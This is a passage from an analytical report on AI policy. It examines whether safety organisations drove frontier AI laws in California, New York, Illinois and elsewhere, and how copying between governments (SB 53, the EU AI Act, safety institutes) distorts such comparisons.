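In CAID's account, the bills that succeed in Colorado mostly deal with specific harms to identifiable victims, build on existing law and do not provoke a large industry campaign. Frontier bills usually have none of these features. This suggests that they need another source of support, which could be safety organisations, but could also be a determined legislator or a company that wants common rules.

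### Do frontier bills rise with other AI bills?

If a general willingness to regulate fully explained the pattern, the states that pass many AI laws would also be the ones that pass frontier laws. Testing this requires separating the two types. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) did so in *The State of State AI*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy non-profit. They tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies, across 42 states. Only 2.9 per cent, or six or seven bills, concerned frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4 per cent fell under "AI safety", a category that includes safety testing and whistleblower protection.

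The next table combines their records with those of Engine and CAID. It lists examples and is not a complete count.

| State | Governing party | Other AI measures | Full frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Seven other bills passed the legislature in 2025 | Yes |
| New York | Democratic | AI companions | Yes |
| Illinois | Democratic | AI in therapy | Yes |
| Washington | Democratic | Chatbots, health insurance, digital likenesses | No |
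| Colorado | Democratic | 13 laws since 2021 | No |
| Texas | Republican | Broad AI law, AI in health care | No |
| Utah | Republican | Mental health chatbots, disclosure in high-risk uses | No; bill failed |

California fits the idea of a general appetite, but Colorado, Washington and Utah do not. However, frontier bills are so rare that their absence from a state is weak evidence against the idea. If each of the 38 bills mainly about AI that CAID counts in Colorado had a 2.9 per cent chance of being a frontier bill, the probability that none would be is 0.971³⁸, or about 33 per cent. Accounting for the near absence of frontier bills anywhere before 2024 would raise that probability.

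Changes over time are more informative. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protections against discrimination by algorithms. By July, states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 a year earlier, and the number of states enacting them had fallen from 39 to 29. Yet in the same year Illinois passed the strictest frontier law so far. A general willingness to regulate can't easily explain why Illinois added this law while Colorado, which also had a Democratic government, weakened its main AI law.

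Frontier laws may have survived better than rules on discrimination because fewer organisations had reason to oppose them. Rules on discrimination affect every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI, whereas frontier laws apply to a handful of large developers, some of which now support them. This explanation would not depend on safety organisations' influence, but it would not explain why legislators proposed frontier laws in the first place.

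Frontier bills may even be more likely to pass than other bills once someone introduces them. Two of the six or seven from 2025 passed both chambers that year, compared with about one in ten of all the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked. But the difference could be luck, because if frontier bills had the same chance as the rest, there would still be a 10 to 14 per cent chance of at least two passing.

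### Legislative capacity and public opinion

A more professional legislature, with more staff and time, might be better able to write technical laws. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear link between professionalism and AI lawmaking, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. They did find that legislators on the committee responsible for a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites their work as showing that states with AI committees passed more consumer protection laws.

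Their own evidence is more useful. They identified 31 states with committees studying AI and analysed all 18 reports the committees had published. The reports consistently stressed benefits over risks and often gave the risks only cursory treatment. Studying AI therefore does not by itself lead officials to worry about catastrophe. California's expert report on frontier models did address catastrophic risk, but Governor Newsom had commissioned it after a fight over a bill on such models.

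Public opinion is the hardest part of political culture to test, because there seem to be no comparable state-by-state polls on frontier AI policy. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that 80 per cent of the country would find the contested state laws reasonable. But Carson is an advocate, and a national figure doesn't show how opinion differs between states.

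*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) gives a rough idea of how large those differences might be. Officials' support for AI regulation was 0.36 points lower on the survey's scale with each step from Democrat to independent to Republican, a gap of about 0.73 points between the two parties. If voters had the same gap, a state with 60 per cent Democrats and 40 per cent Republicans would score only about 0.15 points above a state with the reverse shares. Officials' support rose by more than twice that amount between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

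This estimate is crude because officials are not voters, states may differ in ways that party does not capture, and it covers AI regulation in general. But it suggests that opinion differs much less between states than their laws do. Small differences could still matter if voters in some states cared much more about the issue, which support alone doesn't measure.

### What do the two rivals leave unexplained?

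| Difference | Does company location explain it? | Does political culture explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| California has a frontier law but Texas does not | Partly, since California has more leading developers | Yes, through party control |
| California has one but Washington does not | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| Illinois has one but Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee do not | No | Yes, helped by White House pressure on Republicans |
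| Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan had frontier bills but Washington apparently did not | No | No |
| Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed one in 2025 | No | No |
| Britain took up severe AI risk about three years before France | Partly, through the views of company leaders | Partly, through French industrial policy |
| Australia dropped mandatory rules in 2025 and planned new ones in 2026 | No | No |

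Company location and political culture do not explain the policy changes in California and Australia, because both barely changed in so short a time. The presence of safety organisations does not explain the policy changes well either, since these organisations were active in both places before and after.

The fourth row provides the best case for safety organisations' influence. Washington had the companies, the party and the interest in AI that matter under the rival explanations, while Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee had Republican governments and few developers. The known difference is that Encode and the Secure AI Project sent lobbyists to those three states. An afternoon's search of Washington's lobbying register could weaken this case if it showed that the same groups had also lobbied there and found no sponsor.

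## How much does copying between governments distort the comparison?

Comparing Washington State with Utah makes sense only if neither state's decision depended on the other's, or on California's. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs of marriage and descent across many societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicates of the same original". Social scientists call this Galton's problem. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, quotes a later version by the political scientists Przeworski and Teune, who argue that if places are alike because a policy spread among them, they provide only one independent observation.

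This problem is severe in frontier AI policy. New York and Illinois took much of the wording of their laws from California's, EU rules bind France regardless of what French officials think, and governments have imitated one another's summits and safety institutes. Copying can make safety organisations look more or less influential than they are. As a rough judgement, the three American laws count as about two independent decisions.

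Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, points out that governments can adopt similar policies without copying each other, because the policies have separate domestic causes or follow a common shock. For example, the British and French governments both paid more attention to AI risk in autumn 2026, but they may have been reacting to the same incidents.

### One text in four states

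Massachusetts is the clearest case of copying. A state Senate committee filed S 2630 on 8 October 2025, nine days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The bill follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost word for word. It substitutes the attorney general for California's Office of Emergency Services and changes the name of a public computing cluster from "CalCompute" to "MassCompute". The drafters also dropped a heading, so the lettering restarts at (a) in the middle of Section 2, where California's law starts a new section on incident reports.

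The table compares S 2630 with the three enacted laws, using the two texts above and the comparisons by Davis Wright Tremaine and CSIS.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final text | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts S 2630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for most duties | $500 million | Same | Same | Same |
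| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |

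Some of these provisions are older than SB 53. CSIS traces the training threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so two governments that use it may share a source without either having copied the other. The casualty figure is stronger evidence of copying. Late amendments changed SB 53's figure to 50 people, and the other three states use the same number, so their drafters almost certainly worked from California's final text or something based on it.

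However, copied wording doesn't prove that a state also copied the decision to legislate. Senator Barry Finegold filed a frontier AI bill in Massachusetts in January 2025, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June, both before California's SB 53 gained its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports in July. Legislators in these two states wanted a law before they took California's text. Illinois is more likely to have copied the decision too, since Dougherty describes its law as modelled on the other two and as part of a push for a national framework led by states.

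### Copying a weaker law

The Californian text was often milder than what it replaced. Finegold's first bill set penalties at 5 to 15 per cent of a model's training costs, according to BillTrack50. That would be $5 million to $15 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, whereas S 2630 allows at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act was also rewritten around California's text, and the final version lacks an earlier rule that would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models.

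CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards its benchmark once it was set. California's law may therefore have made other states more likely to legislate while reducing what they required. If so, comparing whether states passed laws would understate the effect of safety organisations in California, because the comparison states also became more likely to pass them. Comparing what the laws require could overstate the effect, because California's example weakened stricter bills elsewhere.

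AI companies had reason to encourage this. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Illinois and supported SB 315. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier backed a broader bill that also covered children's use of chatbots, but dropped it after the negotiations revealed "recommendations and red lines".

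In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 the year before. If its lobbying helped to bring a version of the law to Illinois, the safety organisations that sponsored SB 53 would deserve some credit for the original, but the Illinois law would be poor evidence of what their own lobbying in Illinois achieved.

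### European law in France

The EU's AI Act applies in every member state. It requires developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model is trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The EU's AI Office can extend these extra duties to smaller models it considers dangerous. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above the American threshold and around 15 more between the two thresholds. It concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

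Safety advocates worked on these rules in Brussels. The Act is vague about how developers should comply, so a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, and argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation, but exempts models similar to ones already considered safe and developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS also reports that many civil society organisations took part in both the Code and the American state bills, and that some of them share philanthropic funders.

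Organisations that took part in drafting the Code did not necessarily change its text, and the companies lobbied too. But France was still not an unaffected comparison for Britain, because an advocate who persuaded the Code's drafters could change what was expected of Mistral without meeting anyone in the French government.

France is therefore hard to score. At the end of 2025, Britain was one stage ahead of France if only national decisions count, but three stages behind if the AI Act counts as an enacted French law. Counting the Act in full would hide any effect of Britain's safety organisations and credit the French government with rules it had resisted in 2023. Leaving the Act out would err in the opposite direction, because a government that expects EU rules has little reason to write its own. The lack of a French law is therefore weak evidence that French officials did not want one.

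It is probably best to count the EU as one jurisdiction with one decision, and to compare France with Britain only on matters the French government controls, such as its national institute and its position in EU negotiations. Counting all 27 member states as adopters would record a single law as 27 successes.

### Summits, institutes and the people who move between them

Britain's summit and safety institute gave other governments a model to copy. If a country scores one point for having a national institute, France's creation of INESIA in 2025 cut Britain's lead from two points to one. If French officials were following Britain's example, France's point is spillover. The estimate corrected for it is two points, assuming the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

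Governments also seem to have imitated one another in moving away from safety. France left "safety" out of the title of its 2025 summit, and India did the same in 2026. Britain removed the word from its institute's name, and the United States later did too. These changes may partly be responses to the same event, the change of administration in Washington. In either case, the four governments did not independently judge that safety had become less important.

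CSIS doubts that any one government's model spread to the others. It compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including six state bills, the EU Code and the commitments that 20 companies made at the Seoul summit, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It attributes the similarity to the same people and companies working in several places at once. Bengio supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write California's expert report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Counting safety advocates by country or state would assign each of them to one place and miss their influence in the other.

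### Laws that reach beyond their borders

A law can affect other states even if they don't copy it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. People in Utah can also read a safety framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with Californian law. Comparing developers' conduct in the two states would therefore show no difference, even if the law had changed that conduct a great deal.

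Legislatures' decisions are easier to compare but have the same problem. Legislators in Washington State may have seen little need for a frontier bill once California had regulated the main developers. If they would otherwise have introduced one, California's law lowered Washington's score, and the gap between the two states exaggerates what safety organisations achieved in California. This would help explain why Washington apparently had no frontier bill despite its politics and technology companies, although California's law did not deter legislators in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee.

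Congress could remove the differences between states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft closely follows the three state laws, with the same training threshold, similar safety frameworks and California's deadlines for incident reports. It adds checks by licensed outside organisations every six months. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would affect those three laws most.

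If Congress passed such a bill, the number of enforceable state frontier laws could fall from three to none just as their main provisions began to apply nationwide. In a comparison of states, this would look like a defeat for the safety organisations that had backed the laws. Illinois legislators prepared for something like this by letting developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

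### One success, counted as none or as three

Copying can cause errors in both directions, as an invented and simplified version of the American case shows. Suppose safety organisations caused California's law, and New York and Illinois then copied it, as they would have done without any local lobbying. The two columns differ only in where the organisations have staff and which states serve as the comparison.

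| | Staff only in California | Staff in all three states |
|---|---|---|
| States with staff that have a law | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Comparison states | New York and Illinois | Three states that did not copy |
| Comparison states that have a law | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Apparent effect of local staff | 0 points | 100 points |
| Laws that needed local staff | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| True average effect of local staff | 100 points | 33 points |

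In the left column, copying completely hides the organisations' influence, even though none of the three laws would exist without them. In the right column, it makes their local work look three times as effective as it was. A donor relying on that figure would expect staff in a fourth state to produce a law there, even though local staff made no difference to two of the three existing laws.

Copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a law is twice as likely to appear in a state with a safety presence if the organisations have influence as it is if they don't. Three independent laws would multiply the odds of influence by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, raising even odds to a probability of 89 per cent. One original and two copies would only double the odds, giving a probability of 67 per cent. Since New York's legislature passed its bill independently, it is fairer to count two original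 decisions, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. These figures still assume that neither company location nor politics explains the pattern.

### Separating originals from copies

The simplest remedy is to count what each government added instead of counting whole laws. For Illinois, that means counting its audits but not the definitions it shares with California. Additions can be easy to identify, as in the Massachusetts Legislature's later *Senate No. 3224*. It inserts a duty to publish risk reports into the Californian framework as "subsection (c 1/2)". It also adds independent evaluations, which would have to cover, among other things, how well a developer's models can automate AI research. If safety organisations influenced Massachusetts, the evidence is more likely to be in these additions than in the copied text.

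Dates can show whether an organisation could have helped. For each state, analysts need to know when a safety organisation first contacted the sponsor, when the bill was first drafted and when the source text became public. For example, a group that first approached Massachusetts legislators after 8 October 2025 cannot have prompted S 2630, but one that approached them in the nine days before that date may have given them the text.

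Drafts sometimes contain proof of copying. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) describes how Venezuela copied Mexico's list of tax havens so exactly that it included itself. The missing heading in Massachusetts is a milder example. Such traces show where a text came from, but not who brought it to the government that copied it.

To control for copying, researchers with many cases often add a "spatial lag" to their statistical models. This is the average policy of other places, weighted by how closely each is connected to the place under study. Gilardi warns against relying on geography for the weights. The Swiss cantons of Ticino and Valais share a border, but the only road between them is closed for most of the year. In frontier AI policy, the safety organisations may be what connects places, since the same analyst from the Secure AI Project argued for similar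 bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. Controlling for copying would then remove part of the influence the comparison is meant to measure.

Starke also mentions choosing cases that are unconnected to one another, but few if any remain. Even South Korea, which seems to have adopted frontier rules without much of a local safety community, may have taken its training threshold from abroad. Its law may show only that a country doesn't need its own safety organisations when it can copy rules from governments of countries that have such organisations.
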